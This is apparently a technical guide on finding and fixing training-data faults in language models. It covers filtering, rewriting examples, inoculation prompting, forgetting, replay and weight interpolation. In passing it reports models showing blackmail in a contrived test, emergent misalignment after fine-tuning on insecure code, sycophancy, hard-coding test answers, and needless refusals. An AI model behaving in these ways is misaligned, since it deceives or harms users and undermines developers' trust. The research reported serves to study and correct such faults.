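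In June 2026, Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* also reported that SFT filtering often works surprisingly poorly. The team examined seven possible reasons, using three traits that Gemini has after SFT but other models lack: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test. Because other assistants lack these traits, they can't be explained as habits that come with any assistant persona, so that explanation is unlikely to cover every filtering failure.

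Before running attribution, a developer can check whether the model inherited the error from an earlier training stage. The developer can first test the checkpoint from before the suspect stage, using a prompt that gets it to answer like an assistant, and then train a small adapter on data with no plausible link to the error, such as coding problems. If the error appears in either test, filtering the suspect dataset is unlikely to remove it.

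### Removing data from pretraining

When a model has learned something in pretraining, the developer can filter the pretraining text and retrain from scratch. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did this for dangerous biological knowledge in models of 6.9 billion parameters, because safeguards that only suppress such knowledge, such as refusal training, are easy to undo when a model's parameters are public. The resulting models knew much less about the filtered topic, showed no loss on unrelated tests and resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text meant to teach it. They could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

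This result is much better than most of those for SFT data, as the explanation above predicts. Specialised facts appear in relatively few documents, a classifier can recognise those documents by their topic, and the model could not have learned the facts in an earlier stage. A conversational habit such as presenting both sides has none of these properties. The method requires a complete training run.

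A filter can also remove text that the model would have learned from. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared a random sample of web text, about 670 million tokens, with five filtered versions that kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of the tokens. Models with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered sample. But models with 330 million or more parameters, if trained for long enough, did best with the unfiltered sample, as measured by their loss on three collections of cleaner text.

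Even adding deliberate junk to the training data did little lasting damage. The researchers added web pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the original sample. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with most of these additions than without them. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris", so the model still learns something from it.

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. A linear model has to learn several tasks whose inputs don't overlap, where some tasks stand for useful text and others for junk. If it can represent only r independent patterns, its lowest possible error is

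Σ σⱼ² (over all j > r) + noise

where σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the strength of the patterns, from strongest to weakest. A small model has to leave some patterns out, so junk can displace useful ones. Once r is at least the number of patterns, the sum is zero and the junk does no harm.

The researchers estimate that, for a pool of 240 trillion tokens, close to a full web crawl, training on unfiltered text would start to outperform training on a standard filtered version at about 10³⁰ operations. They put the largest existing pretraining runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, so filtering for quality still makes sense at that scale for now. Their experiments used models of up to 7 billion parameters and included no post-training.

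The study is a weaker argument against targeted removal than its title suggests. Average loss can improve while a specific error remains, and Mohri and colleagues make an exception for the kind of data that someone debugging a model usually looks for. They expect a model of any size to learn the wrong capital if "The capital of France is Copenhagen" appears often in its training data. Such text seems to be rare. In a small check on four subjects, web pages that supported the right answer to a test question were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. Deleting only the contradicting pages would remove very little useful text, whereas even the loosest filter in the study discarded about half of the tokens.

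## Does rewriting or adding examples work better than removing them?

Rewriting examples usually changes a model's behaviour more than deleting them does, but a bad rewrite does more damage than a bad deletion. Adding examples makes most sense when the data doesn't cover a case, because then there is nothing to delete or rewrite.

Deletion only withdraws a lesson. If g(x, y) is the training gradient from a prompt x with response y, deleting the example changes the total gradient by

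−g(x, y)

while replacing the response with a new one, ỹ, changes it by

g(x, ỹ) − g(x, y)

A rewrite therefore removes an example and adds one that teaches the replacement behavior. The new example can still have an effect when many other examples teach the same fault, or when the model learned the fault at an earlier stage. For example, switching the labels on OLMo 2's bad preference pairs worked better than removing them. Rewriting can also fail, as when Rosser and Lee stripped the bold markers from OLMo 3's training data.

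### The same examples, deleted or rewritten

Luo, Wang and colleagues compared the two options directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*. They targeted abstention, which means declining a question that has no reliable answer. They ranked 64,000 SFT examples by their EK-FAC influence on 300 questions that a model should decline, then took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from each end of the ranking. "Helpful" examples were predicted to encourage abstention, and "harmful" ones to discourage it. In one harmful example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response compares them in vague terms anyway.

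The researchers deleted each set, doubled its weight or replaced its responses, then retrained four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced each response with one of 80 stock refusals or, to push the models the other way, one of 20 statements of agreement to comply. As a control, they made the same changes to random sets of 1,600 examples.

Deletion and upweighting had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and changing the weight or the number of examples produced no clear pattern. Rewriting moved all four models in the intended direction, and rewriting more examples generally had a larger effect. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined after the researchers rewrote responses to encourage abstention.

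| Model | No change | Random set | "Helpful" set | "Harmful" set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Influence scores can therefore identify useful examples even when deleting those examples achieves nothing. On the smallest model, examples chosen by influence scores had larger and longer-lasting effects than those chosen by TRAK, a probe or several simpler methods. Many of the probe's top examples probably already contained refusals, which left little to rewrite. Scores from the smallest model also identified effective examples for the other three, so a developer may not need to score the data with a large model.

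The models also began declining more questions they should have answered. After the researchers rewrote the harmful set, the share of OLMo 2 7B's refusals that were justified fell from 77% to 68%. Its overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain hardly changed (70.1% before, 70.0% after), so the new needless refusals roughly cancelled out the new justified ones. Luo and colleagues call the penalty minor, but rewriting is worthwhile only if an invented answer does more harm than a needless refusal.

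Other side effects were small. The 1B model's score on school mathematics fell from 38.7% to about 36%, but rewriting random examples lowered it as much. The gains were largest on questions with no known answer and questions with a false premise, the two kinds that the researchers had used to compute the scores. On questions that lacked necessary context, rewriting the influential examples often worked less well than rewriting random ones. A developer who wants better abstention in general would need a broader set of target questions.

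### The price in safety

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 7B with refusal of harmful requests as the target. In the table, WJB-Harmful measures how well the model resists harmful requests, and XSTest is meant to show whether it avoids needless refusals. Higher is better for both. "Helpful" and "harmful" now refer to an example's predicted effect on refusal.

| Change to 1,600 examples | WJB-Harmful | XSTest |
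|---|---|---|
| None | 0.792 | 0.516 |
| Delete "harmful" set | 0.784 | 0.516 |
| Double weight of "helpful" set | 0.779 | 0.536 |
| Rewrite "harmful" set to refuse | 0.831 | 0.368 |
| Rewrite "helpful" set to refuse | 0.880 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random set to refuse | 0.795 | 0.504 |
| Rewrite "helpful" set to comply | 0.334 | 0.252 |
| Rewrite random set to comply | 0.346 | 0.444 |

Rewriting the helpful set as refusals gave the best protection against harmful requests but halved the XSTest score to 0.252. The researchers interpret this drop as a substantial risk of needless refusal and suggest that their 300 target prompts were too broad. The size of that risk is uncertain because XSTest fell to the same score when they rewrote the same examples to comply, which is hard to explain by needless refusal. The model's score on another set of harmless requests also rose from 0.644 to 0.764 after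 the refusal rewrite.

The last row shows how much harm a bad rewrite can do. Replacing 1,600 random responses with sentences such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request" cut the WJB-Harmful score by more than half, while deleting 1,600 random examples only lowered it to 0.763. A developer who uses software to rewrite examples in bulk should therefore check the replacements as carefully as the choice of examples.

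### Finding the fault before training

The methods described so far start from an error someone has noticed. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (June 2026) describes a way to predict from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen. Goodfire sells the technique as part of Silico, its platform for model developers. The numbers below come from the accompanying paper by Bhalla and colleagues.

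They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept. They group related features and sort the preference pairs into clusters by the concepts that appear in either response. For each pair i and feature group m, they compute

u = (features active only in the preferred response − features active only in the rejected one) / features in the group

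If six of a group's 20 features are active only in the preferred response and one is active only in the rejected response, u is 0.25. The prediction for a cluster is its average u minus the average u for the rest of the data. The subtraction matters because preferred responses may be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

The team tested the predictions on Llama 3.1 8B with Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs used to train OLMo 3. The predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the feature groups changed after DPO (R² = 0.9). A second version, which predicts changes for particular kinds of prompt, explained 58%. Both figures are for responses to Dolci prompts, so the predictions may be less accurate for real users' prompts.

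The search found several faults that few developers would think to test for. Some preferred responses complied with harmful requests that the user had presented as fiction. Others flattered users who proposed nonsensical physics. Still others answered requests for help on sensitive topics with links, and the trained model then invented links.

Bhalla and colleagues tried four ways to stop a model from learning such a concept:

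- Filtering removes the examples or words that express it.
- Inoculation prompting adds a request for it to the training prompt.
- Activation steering pushes the model's activations towards it during training, so that the model has less reason to learn it.
- Reward shaping subtracts a score for the concept from the reward.

The last three share a principle that is easiest to see in the DPO loss. With a correction for the concept, the loss on a preference pair becomes

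−log σ(β·Δ + λ·Δs)

Δ is how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response and away from the rejected one, and Δs is how much more strongly the preferred response expresses the concept. The constants β and λ set the strength of each term. At the start of training, Δ is zero and the pair's effect on the model is proportional to 1 − σ(λ·Δs). This factor is 0.5 when both responses express the concept equally, but only 0.12 when λ·Δs is 2. Pairs that differ mainly in the unwanted concept therefore affect the model much less, while other pairs keep their effect.

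The team tested the fixes on a known fault, a habit of mentioning goblins, which was one of five traits it had planted in the training data. The habit was inspired by a real fault in OpenAI's models. The trained model mentioned goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated questions, and all four fixes greatly reduced that rate. However, the researchers built the goblin detector from examples they had generated for that purpose, so the experiment is better evidence that the fixes work on a known fault than that the search would find an unknown one.

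Goodfire also claims that training on the debugged data improves both safety and performance. Ordinary DPO improves performance but reduces safety, as Ai2 also found with OLMo 3. In tests on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping raised refusal of harmful requests while keeping much of DPO's gain in accuracy. Both therefore improved compared with the model before DPO, but the paper doesn't show that the repaired model consistently matched the accuracy of ordinary DPO. Reward shaping also changes the training objective rather than the data, and filtering the data gave less consistent results.

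The fixes worked less well on faults that occurred only with particular prompts. For invented links, physics flattery and two other behaviours, the best fix reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. The model still invented more links than it had before DPO. Goodfire expects that a full repair will require other methods, such as rewriting the relevant examples.

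Bhalla and colleagues suggest that these behaviours are hard to separate from related ones. Outside the physics cluster, few preference pairs clearly rewarded flattery, and the model already flattered users before DPO. Strengthening the reward shaping barely reduced flattery in general and eventually lowered accuracy. Similarly, a fix aimed at one formatting feature, such as bold text, often reduced others, such as emoji and tables.

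### Adding the missing cases

Added examples have to outweigh the faulty ones, which stay in the data. Suppose Alice's model cannot tell the five cars labelled "animal" from k new cars labelled "vehicle". The loss on these pictures is lowest when the model gives "vehicle" the probability

k / (k + 5)

Changing the answer takes six new pictures of cars, and reaching 90% confidence takes 45, whereas relabelling the original five requires no new pictures. Adding examples is therefore more useful when nobody can identify the faulty ones, or when the existing examples are all correct but one-sided.

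Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of the second kind in *Inoculation Prompting*. A user proposes the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. The proposed answer is always right, so the model learns to agree with users even when they are wrong. Every response is accurate, and deleting some of them would leave the same pattern in the rest. The direct fix is to add the missing examples, in which the user makes a mistake and the model corrects it, and the researchers trained a comparison model this way.

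Developers can have a language model write such examples. In the goblin experiment, GPT-4.1-mini wrote two answers to each chosen prompt, one with the planted trait and one without. To repair a model, a developer could create pairs the same way and mark the answer without the trait as better. Because one model writes both answers to the same prompt, they should differ in little besides the trait, which limits what else the model being repaired learns from them.

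The researchers used about 13,700 such pairs to help teach each trait, but they had first rewritten 87,000 SFT responses. If a model almost never showed a trait before preference training, DPO could teach it only with settings that harmed other abilities. Teaching a response that the model never gives will therefore probably also need SFT examples, not just preference pairs.

The new examples also have to resemble the prompts on which the model fails. The good conversations in Dubiński and colleagues' repair did not resemble those prompts.

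### Asking for the unwanted trait

Inoculation prompting keeps the training responses unchanged but edits each prompt to ask for the unwanted trait. When the developer later runs the model without that request, the trait appears less often than it would have after ordinary training. Two teams developed the method at the same time and published it in October 2025.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems whose answers were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompts, the model later answered other questions in English but still often used capitals. An instruction about capitals had the opposite effect. Filtering out examples could not have separated the two traits, because every example had both.

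This is probably because the instruction makes the trait less surprising. If the instruction raises the probability p of a Spanish word from 0.01 to 0.9, the factor 1 − p in that word's gradient falls from 0.99 to 0.1, so the model has much less to learn from that word. The model still has to learn the capitals, which the instruction does not mention.

The same team used the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to prevent emergent misalignment. It greatly reduced misaligned answers after fine-tuning on three datasets, one of them insecure code. A similar-looking prompt with no mention of bad behaviour did not have this effect. Even with the malicious instruction, the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. To prevent a specific error, a developer therefore has to describe that error in the instruction.

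Wichers and colleagues tested the method on smaller open models. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. The inoculation prompts asked for code that would pass only that test. With two of the four prompts, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before fine-tuning, even though every training solution was hard-coded. In another experiment, all restaurant reviews that mentioned ambience had high ratings and all others had low ones. A prompt describing this pattern recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the misleading correlation.

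Finding a good prompt takes some trial and error. Prompts that brought out the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four tests. But the method can be sensitive to wording. In the sycophancy experiment, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" was much less effective. The rule of thumb about pre-training behaviour also fails if the model ignores or refuses the request. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts asking for misaligned behaviour often failed to produce it, and chose the best of ten rephrasings, "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

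The main side effect is that a prompt can bring the trait back. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave on request. One of them, Qwen 2.5, also complied with harmful instructions more often in general. Tan and colleagues could still get misaligned answers from their inoculated models by using system prompts about writing code, even though they had not trained with those prompts. A developer should therefore test an inoculated model on both ordinary prompts and prompts that resemble the inoculation prompt.

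Inoculation can also affect traits that the developer wants to keep. The Spanish instruction made GPT-4.1, but not Qwen2.5-7B, use capitals less often. Wichers and colleagues found no significant loss on the main tasks when they used inoculation prompts with clean data, but one model became worse at following instructions.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) tries to reduce both side effects by using the inoculation prompt only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. The clean examples get a mixture of neutral prompts, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The paper reports that this narrows the range of prompts that bring the trait back and preserves the desired traits. The method requires the developer to know which examples are clean, and filtering is hard for the same reason.

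Most of these successes come from small datasets in which researchers had planted the fault. When Bhalla and colleagues tried inoculation prompting on the real preference data that had weakened refusal, they could not get consistent improvements and left it out of their results.

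## Why does fixing one error cause others, and what prevents it?

A training step that corrects one answer also shifts others, because they all depend on the same parameters. As in TracIn, the size of the shift depends on two gradients: g, for the loss on a batch of corrections, and h, for the loss on some other example. A step of size η on the corrections changes the other example's loss by about

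−η · (g · h)

Suppose a model has two parameters, η is 0.1, g is (1, 2) and h is (2, −1.5). The loss on the corrections falls by 0.1 · (1² + 2²) = 0.5. The dot product is 1 · 2 + 2 · (−1.5) = −1, so the other example's loss rises by 0.1. Lowering the first parameter reduces both losses, but lowering the second reduces the loss on the corrections and raises the other example's loss.

Replay means mixing old training data into the corrections. If the developer adds the other example to the batch, the step follows the sum of the gradients, (3, 0.5). The loss on the other example then falls by 0.525 instead of rising, while the loss on the corrections falls by 0.4, a fifth less than it would without replay.

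In real language models, the changes that help a new task hurt old tasks more than they help them. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compared the gradients of new and old tasks one parameter at a time. The change that helped the new task also helped the old one for 25–50% of the parameters but harmed it for the rest, and the total effect on the old task was negative.

### From a shifted loss to a wrong answer

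A small rise in loss affects users only when another answer overtakes the right one. Jin and Ren (2024), in *What Will My Model Forget?*, traced one such case in the language model FLAN-T5. After they corrected its answer to a multiple-choice question about evaluation research, the model judged that "How can you lose weight quickly?" and "How do I lose weight in a short time?" were not duplicates, though it had previously answered correctly. The table gives the logits (the scores the model turns into probabilities) for the first word of its answer.

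| Word | Evaluation question, before and after | Weight-loss question, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| "Not" | −6.05 → −9.43 | −2.30 → −2.56 |
| "Duplicates" | −6.24 → −10.02 | −2.23 → −2.63 |

Neither word was a likely answer to the evaluation question, so their logits could fall by more than 3 there without any visible effect. About a tenth of that fall carried over to the weight-loss question, where the two logits had been only 0.07 apart, and the logit for "duplicates" fell slightly more. This effect would be hard to predict from reading the two questions.

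Both words were absent from the correct answer the model was learning, which may be typical. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) froze different parts of several language models during training to see where forgetting occurs. For tokens that rarely appear in the new data, forgetting was concentrated in the output embeddings (the vectors a model uses to compute each token's score).

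Some corrections also do more damage than others. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes much of the harm to tokens where the training data contradicts a confident prediction, such as when a response says "truncated icosahedron" but the model strongly expects "ball". Leaving such tokens out of the loss greatly reduced forgetting. The paper's method instead gives them less weight, and it matched ordinary fine-tuning on the target task in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. That result may not carry over to debugging, where the target error is often a confident mistake, because giving those tokens less weight would also weaken the correction the developer wants.

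### Side effects of the changed data

Deleting a training example also removes anything correct the model learned from it. This is why Koh and Liang's hospital model misclassified children, and probably why one of Rosser and Lee's filtered models never became a proper assistant.

Adding correct examples can also cause negative flips. In *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets*, Benkert, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2024) repeatedly added labelled images to a training set and retrained a classifier. Accuracy rose throughout, but the negative flip rate between rounds fell only on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and rose on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. It also rose when they made the number of examples per class uneven. They suggest that a class with few examples has an unstable boundary, so each new example shifts it more. The risk is therefore greatest where data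 is scarce, which is also where developers usually add examples and most need them.

A model that can no longer use one misleading cue may rely more on another. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) created pictures of cars in which both the background and a nearby object could be used to predict the right label. Methods that reduced a model's reliance on one cue tended to increase its reliance on the other. This happens because the loss on those pictures rises once the first cue is gone, and gradient descent can easily lower it again by strengthening the second. A developer who covers the coloured patches in skin-lesion photographs should therefore also test for other cues, such as rulers or pen marks.

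Narrow training data can change a model's behaviour far outside the data's subject, as in emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) first showed this by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which it gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions. The same code had no such effect when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misalignment therefore came from examples of an assistant giving people flawed code without telling them, rather than from the code itself.

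*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found that this kind of training strengthens features inside the model that correspond to a misaligned persona. Making the assistant a little more malicious lowers the loss on all the bad examples at once, and that change affects every topic. In Paulo and colleagues' experiment, about 295 pieces of bad career advice were enough to cause it. A developer who rewrites responses in bulk therefore risks more than errors on the topic of the rewrites, because a few hundred careless ones could change the model's character.

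### Randomness between training runs

Retraining causes some negative flips, which are new errors on examples the old model got right, even when the data hasn't changed. Starting both runs from the same pretrained model doesn't prevent them. When Yan and colleagues fine-tuned one pretrained network twice on the same photographs of plants and animals, the second model was wrong on 7.8% of the test images where the first had been right.

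Averaging the outputs of several networks cancels out much of the randomness. Yan and colleagues found that the negative flip rate on ImageNet was 6.4% between single networks but 1.7% between two averaged groups of 16. But the developer has to run all 16 networks for every prediction.

Continuing to train the old model takes much less compute. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) did this in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, after adding new examples to three text-classification datasets. On customers' questions to a bank, the negative flip rate was 3.0% when they restarted from the pretrained model and 1.6% when they continued from the old classifier, with the same accuracy. But when they added a whole new class to a set of news articles, continuing from the old model gave no fewer negative flips than restarting from the pretrained model.

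### How large is the damage now?

Recent measurements suggest that a short, careful fine-tune of a current language model loses a few per cent of its earlier right answers. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-4B on 256 medical exam questions, then tested it on 2,048 questions about science, common sense and arithmetic. The model went from right to wrong on 3.56% of the test questions, or about 73, and from wrong to right on 3.61%. Average accuracy rose by 0.05 percentage points, which would have hidden the new errors.

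The learning rate can matter more than anything else. Cho and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,024 examples of judging a writer's stance in Chinese, with two runs at each of five learning rates.

| Learning rate | Gain on the new task (points) | Earlier right answers kept | Change on the worst other task (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | +12.0 | 97.0% | −0.5 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁷ | +3.3 | 94.7% | −2.2 |
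| 10⁻⁶ | +10.5 | 89.6% | −9.6 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | +9.7 | 82.2% | −19.6 |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2.1 | 32.9% | −63.2 |

The gain at 3 × 10⁻⁷ varied a lot between the two runs, so the dip there may be chance. The losses follow a clear pattern, and the lowest rate was best on every measure. A developer whose repair causes too many negative flips should therefore try a lower learning rate before anything more elaborate. A lower rate usually needs more steps to reach the same fix, so training takes more computing time.

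How much a model forgets also depends on the kind of data it is trained on. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared almost 30 pairs of models, question by question, before and after further training. Most forgetting was low to moderate. It was lowest after fine-tuning on small sets of reasoning examples, the case most like a repair. Models trained narrowly on programming problems forgot much more. Larger models generally forgot less.

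Part of that loss came from a change in answer format. Some of the programming models answered multiple-choice questions with a number instead of the required letter, or put the answer inside a piece of code. The models may have kept the knowledge, but software that requires a letter would still fail.

Damage also differs between model families. *CapTrack* (2026) measured forgetting separately for each ability. After instruction tuning, response coverage, one of its measures of helpfulness, fell by 0.9% for Qwen models, 14.1% for Llama models and 18.5% for Gemma models. Their understanding of text in the prompt hardly changed. A training recipe that was safe for one model may not be safe for another.

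### Replaying old data

Jin and Ren tested replay on a stream of individual corrections, each taking 30 training steps. Every few steps, they added a small batch of old examples and penalised the model for moving away from its original outputs on them. The table shows how far accuracy on old examples fell by the end of the stream, as a share of the original accuracy.

| Model and method | No replay | Random replay | Replay of examples at risk |
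|---|---|---|---|
| BART0, all parameters | 9.3% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| FLAN-T5 (780 million parameters), all parameters | 3.3% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| FLAN-T5 (780 million parameters), LoRA | 5.5% | 3.3% | 0.3% |
| FLAN-T5 (3 billion parameters), LoRA | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.1% |

To find the examples at risk, Jin and Ren made a set of practice corrections and recorded which old answers each one broke. They then trained a small model to predict these breakages from the text of the correction and the text of the old example. Its predictions were far from perfect, but replaying the examples it flagged still worked better than replaying random ones in every case. The drawback is that all the practice corrections have to be made first. *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations* (2024) suggests that the predictions can be fairly simple, because a few patterns explain most of the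 variation in which new examples damage which old ones.

Replay did not weaken the fixes here. More than 95% of fixes worked immediately, but later fixes undid some of the earlier ones. In one case, only 67% still worked at the end of the stream, compared with 74% with targeted replay. Developers who make fixes one after another should therefore keep testing the earlier ones.

How much replay a developer needs depends on the data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They found that the loss on pretraining text rises by about

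A · D^β / ((1 + Bp) · N)^α + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens and p is the share of pretraining data in the mix. The other letters are constants for each kind of text. Replay therefore acts like a larger model, since it multiplies N by 1 + Bp.

Bethune and colleagues conclude that 1% of pretraining data is enough to prevent forgetting, with almost no harm to performance on the target task. But by their constants, setting p = 1% reduces the first term only to about half its size for Wikipedia articles, compared with a quarter for scientific papers and less than a twentieth for mathematics problems.

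Many developers don't have the pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had the model write its own. Given only the marker that opens a document, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct produced text that resembled its pretraining data. While training it to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, they penalised changes in its predictions on this text. The penalty for each token is the KL divergence,

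Σ p_old · log(p_old / p_new)

summed over all the tokens that could come next. It is zero if the predictions stay the same. This almost completely eliminated forgetting on three tests of general knowledge and science, and it worked equally well on text from OLMo 3's pretraining data.

Replaying the OLMo 3 text with ordinary training caused more forgetting than no replay. This is probably because ordinary training teaches the model to imitate the new text, whereas the KL penalty only discourages it from changing. Developers who replay somebody else's data should therefore use the penalty.

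The replayed data also has to be broad. When Cho and colleagues taught Qwen3-4B the Chinese stance task, accuracy on four other tasks fell by 4.3 points on average. Replaying data from one old task reduced the loss only to 4.0 points. Replaying data from four old tasks turned it into a gain of about 1 point, even though none of them was among the tested tasks. The stance task improved by almost the same amount in every case.

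Replay weakens the fix if it replaces corrections. With a fixed budget of 256 examples, Cho and colleagues replaced 59 medical questions with old questions that the model had answered itself. The loss on the worst-affected other task shrank from 1.56 to 0.68 points, but the gain on medical questions fell from 1.17 to 0.49. It therefore makes sense to keep all the corrections and add replay to them, even though training takes longer.

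Replay can even strengthen the fix. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) found that replay helped small models learn the target task as well as if they had up to 1.87 times as much target data. In an 8-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy at navigating websites by up to 4.5%. The benefit was largest when the pretraining data contained little of the target material, and it disappeared when pretraining had already included most of the target data. Replay may therefore help most with errors caused by missing data.

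But replay fails if the model has no spare capacity for the new material. Marek and colleagues trained small models on English and then on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other. With a strong KL penalty, models pretrained this heavily never reached the target loss in Spanish. Small models with very long pretraining are therefore the hardest to repair without side effects.

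Both kinds of replay also work against emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) finds that a KL penalty significantly reduced it, but warns that the penalty could give disappointing results on unusual tasks. The paper recommends mixing in carefully selected safety examples, which left the model able to learn harmless new tasks. The model could also still learn the narrow bad behaviour in the data, so this method limits the spread of a fault without removing it. Examples from general domains worked better than examples on the same subject as the fine-tuning data.

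### Copying the old model where it was right

Distillation trains a new model to reproduce another model's outputs. Yan and colleagues' method, focal distillation, concentrates on inputs that the old model got right. It adds this term to the loss on each training example:

(α + β · c) · ½‖z_new − z_old‖²

The vectors z are the two models' logits, and c is 1 if the old model was right and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, an example that the old model got right counts six times as much as one it got wrong. When the researchers trained the same network twice on ImageNet, distillation with these weights cut the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and raised the error rate only from 30.29% to 30.47%. With β = 20, both rates were higher than with no distillation.

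Those two networks were trained on the same data, so comparing them did not test a data fix. In a test closer to debugging, the new model had twice as many images per class as the old one. The share of positive flips (old errors that the new model corrects) can be calculated from the paper's other figures, and it shows how many corrections were lost by protecting against new errors.

| Training method | Negative flips | Positive flips | New model's error rate |
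|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.98% | 8.91% | 23.65% |
| Focal distillation | 2.85% | 6.53% | 24.77% |

Focal distillation prevented 1.13 points of new errors but also prevented 2.38 points of corrections. It was therefore worthwhile only if a new error did more than twice as much harm as an old error left uncorrected.

The new model loses corrections partly because α makes it copy the old model's mistakes too. Yan and colleagues could not drop α, because distilling only the old model's right answers was much less effective. A developer targeting a specific error can reduce the problem by leaving the failure set, and anything similar, out of the distillation data.

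Another approach is to set a limit in advance, so that training minimises the loss subject to

negative flip rate ≤ limit

A count of flips has no useful gradient, so in practice training penalises a smoother quantity, such as the distance from the old model's outputs on examples it got right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) applies such a penalty to image classifiers that have to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs an attacker has altered slightly to cause a mistake. A classifier that resists more attacks overall can still fail against some that its predecessor resisted.

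Angioni and colleagues train the new model with a loss that has three parts. The first rewards right answers, the second keeps the model close to an improved model that already exists, and the third keeps it close to the old model only where the old model was right, so it doesn't have to copy the old model's mistakes. They proved that this kind of limit on new errors doesn't slow the rate at which a model improves with more data. But a limit that holds on the training data may not hold on new inputs, so the developer still has to test the model on them. If no available model can satisfy both the limit and the corrections, the fix will be incomplete.

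### Mixing old and new weights

Interpolation needs no change to the training. The developer keeps the old parameters, trains the new ones and takes a weighted average:

θ = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

Applying only part of a fix can prevent new errors because the full fix often moves the model further than necessary. Suppose the right answer to a target error trails the model's answer by 0.5 logits, and the fix puts it 2 ahead. On another input, the right answer was 1 ahead, and the fix leaves it 0.5 behind. If the logits change in proportion to the parameters, making half the parameter change puts the right answers ahead by 0.75 and 0.25, so the model gets both inputs right.

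Schumann and colleagues tested the method on RoBERTa, a small language model, after adding more examples of the existing classes. Each cell gives accuracy, then the negative flip rate.

| Dataset | Restarted from the pretrained model | Continued from the old model | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice-assistant requests | 83.4%, 3.3% | 83.2%, 2.8% | 83.4%, 1.4% |
| Banking questions | 86.2%, 3.0% | 86.3%, 1.6% | 85.5%, 0.8% |
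| News articles | 88.0%, 3.4% | 88.3%, 2.4% | 88.0%, 1.5% |

Interpolation more than halved the negative flips compared with starting again, and the differences in accuracy were within the margin of error. It did about as well as or better than elastic weight consolidation, which nearly doubled the training time. A developer can also change α in minutes if users complain about new errors, whereas most other protections require another training run.

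Averaging can remove the fix. When Schumann and colleagues added new classes, accuracy on those classes quickly fell to zero once the old weights dominated the average, because the old model had not learned them. Averaging is therefore more likely to undo a repair that teaches something entirely new than one that adjusts a close decision. The developer should check the held-out failures when choosing α.

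Interpolation has also failed on larger language models. Harmon and colleagues mixed the weights of three 7-billion-parameter models with those of the checkpoints they came from. For two of them, even a small share of the old weights lowered performance, and the method did not reliably reduce forgetting. They suspect that long training had moved the weights too far apart. Schumann and colleagues' results support this explanation. The model they restarted from pretraining ended up three times as far from the old model as the one they had continued training, and the weights in between performed badly. Interpolation therefore makes sense after a short repair but not after full retraining.

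### Protecting margins

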